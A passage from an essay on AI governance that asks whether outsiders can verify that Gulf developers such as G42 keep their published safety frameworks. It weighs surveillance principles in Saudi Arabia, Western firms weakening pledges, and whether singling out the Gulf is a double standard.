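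If G42's framework works this way, it is more than publicity and may make the company's models safer. But an unpublished manual could guide staff just as well. Outsiders want publication to give them a reason to believe that the company follows its framework, and the document's usefulness to staff isn't one.

Publishing a safety framework still gives critics a standard to cite. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* makes this point about the region's AI ethics principles, which cover different risks but raise the same question. Saudi Arabia's principles generally prohibit AI systems for mass surveillance, but they aren't legally binding, and the authority that wrote them can't enforce them. Riyadh's municipality has put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", a phrase the state is free to interpret. The article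 argues that campaigners can use the published principles to demand an explanation.

Arab Center Washington DC also claims that Gulf governments designed such documents to project accountability without enforcing it. The lack of enforcement is easy to confirm, but the motive is much harder to establish because a government that sincerely wanted to start with voluntary rules could have published the same text.

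### Promises that don't bind yet

This may matter little today. If G42's models are far too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, the framework requires little beyond routine tests, and *g* is small because passing them would delay nothing. Skipping a test would probably do no harm. An outsider could reasonably put the chance of a serious breach at 2%, and the absence of any reported breach could lower that estimate by at most two percentage points, however good detection was.

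This is a good reason not to be alarmed about current Gulf models, but it also limits what the developers can prove by behaving well now. A company that keeps a promise when doing so requires no sacrifice hasn't shown that it would keep it when a valuable model was ready and a rival was about to launch. G42 has probably not had to make such a decision, but Western developers have faced some, and several loosened their promises.

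The weakness of today's models is also a reason to improve detection early. A developer risks little by letting an auditor inspect its tests while they show nothing alarming. It may be much less willing once the auditor could find something that would stop a launch.

### Is it a double standard to single out the Gulf?

Gulf officials could fairly object that Western critics are holding them to a standard that Western companies don't meet. A skipped test is as hard for the public to detect in San Francisco as in Abu Dhabi. A free press didn't stop American developers from publicly weakening their pledges, or get Mistral to publish a framework on time in France. Dyck and colleagues estimate that most corporate fraud in the United States goes undetected. Research cited by Heese and colleagues finds that American local newspapers often cover nearby companies leniently when those companies buy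 advertising. Arab Center Washington DC, a critic of Gulf surveillance, says its concerns are not unique to the Gulf.

Part of this objection is right. It would be a double standard to assume G42 is more likely to breach its framework simply because it is Emirati, or to treat silence from Google as proof of good conduct but silence from G42 as suspicious. It would also be odd to worry about the Gulf and ignore China, where developers build stronger models and where reporters and campaigners also have little freedom.

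The argument about detection avoids the problem if people ask of every promise, wherever it is made, who could expose a breach and what would happen to that person. Someone who leaked a test schedule would face much worse consequences in Abu Dhabi than in California because of the UAE's criminal law, not because of anyone's opinion of Emiratis. Martinez's result doesn't rest on one Western organisation's opinion either, since he found a similar pattern when he replaced Freedom House's ratings with a separate measure of democracy.

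Applied consistently, the argument will sometimes favour Gulf developers. Outsiders could much more easily check the claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack if it were made about an open K2 model than if it were made about a model Anthropic had not released.
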